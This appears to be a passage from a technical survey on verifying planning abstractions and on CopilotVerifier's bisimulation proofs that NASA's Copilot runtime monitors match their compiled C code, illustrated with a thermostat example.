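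Luo (2023), in *Automated Verification of Propositional Agent Abstraction for Classical Planning via CTLK*, treats the finite case as a model-checking problem in CTLK, which is the logic CTL with an added operator for knowledge. The operator describes an imagined observer who sees only the high-level facts and "knows" whatever is true in every reachable state where those facts are the same as in the current state. The requirement that the high-level facts determine when an action is possible then becomes "whenever the program for the action can run, the observer knows that it can". Luo's prototype ran such checks on several domains from classical planning. The designer still has to provide the mapping.

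The syntactic method of Fang and colleagues covers some infinite cases by restricting what the high-level theory can express. Its formulas can refer only to integers, and can express addition, subtraction, comparison and divisibility by a fixed number. Every formula in this arithmetic has an equivalent without quantifiers, which removes one of the obstacles to forgetting. Such a theory can record how many blocks are above block C, but it cannot refer to individual blocks.

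None of these methods chooses the mapping or the purpose of the abstraction. Banihashemi and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to draft abstract domains for a stated purpose. They checked the drafts with a planner, a plan validator and human experts, but did not verify them formally. A validator confirms that one plan works in one problem, so it can't establish soundness, which concerns every sequence of actions in every model.

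### Proving that flight software matches its specification

Proving bisimulation can take little work if the two systems have similar structures. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes CopilotVerifier, a tool that produces such proofs for runtime monitors, which are programs that watch a vehicle during operation and raise an alarm when something goes wrong. Engineers at NASA write monitors in a language called Copilot (unrelated to the coding assistants), and a compiler turns them into C programs. CopilotVerifier proves, for one monitor at a time, that the C program is bisimilar to the original, rather than proving that the compiler is always correct.

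One example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures, turns the heating on if the average is below 18 degrees and turns it off if it is above 21. In the Copilot version, the temperatures form an endless sequence that starts with five values of 19.5. The C version stores only five temperatures in an array, with an index that marks the oldest. At each step it overwrites the oldest and moves the index on by one, returning to the start after the fifth place.

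Suppose the first two readings are 38.2 and 5.9 degrees. After the first, the average is 23.2 and the heating turns off at the next step. After the second, the average is 20.5 and nothing happens.

The bisimulation pairs a state of the Copilot program with a state of the C program if the five current values of the sequence equal the five numbers in the array, read from the index onwards. CopilotVerifier proves three things:

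1. The two initial states form such a pair.
2. If both programs take one step from any such pair with the same sensor reading, they reach another such pair.
3. In that step, both programs raise the same alarms with the same values.

The tool breaks these into small goals and passes them to a logic solver, by default the same Z3 that Cui, Kuang and Liu use. The initial states of the thermostat need five goals, one for each number. The step needs 44, of which ten compare values, thirty check that the program never reads or writes outside the array, and four concern the alarms. The solver doesn't handle bisimulation itself, which is outside the kinds of logic it supports. The conclusion that the two programs behave alike forever follows from the general argument that a relation with these properties is a bisimulation.

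Determinism makes the proof simpler. A bisimulation proof generally has to find a matching move for every move of either system. Here, each program has exactly one next state once the sensor reading is fixed, so no search for a matching move is needed. Comparing the two next states covers both directions, so proving only a simulation would take the same work. Scott and colleagues also treat a whole call of the C program's step function as a single move, so they don't have to match its intermediate states.

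When the solver checks one step from arbitrary related states, it may include states that never occur. In one example, a correct program reads a two-element array at a position that alternates between 1 and 0. The solver starts from an arbitrary position, so it cannot rule out that the position is outside the array, and it rejects the program. The user has to add the fact that the position is always less than 2, which the tool then assumes without proof.

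Decimal arithmetic causes similar failures. By default, the tool checks only that both programs apply the same operations in the same order, without calculating the results. If the C compiler replaces 150/255 with its value and the Copilot version keeps the division, the proof fails even though the programs agree.

Scott and colleagues finished the tool in just under a year, writing 1,854 lines of code on top of existing libraries. It found several bugs in the Copilot compiler. In one, the sign function returned 1 for zero in the C program and 0 in the Copilot version. For a monitor that detects when a drone comes too close to another aircraft, the solver took less than a second on the main goal. Scott and colleagues also worked with a team at NASA's Langley Research Center and used the tool on monitors that flew on drones there and warned of dangerous changes of flight mode, such as a switch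 to autopilot without a GPS signal.

The proof assumes that the C compiler and the tool's models of both languages are correct. It also assumes that the code that responds to an alarm never changes the monitor's memory. It shows only that the two programs match, so if an engineer writes the wrong temperature limit in Copilot, the C program will have the same wrong limit and the proof will still succeed.
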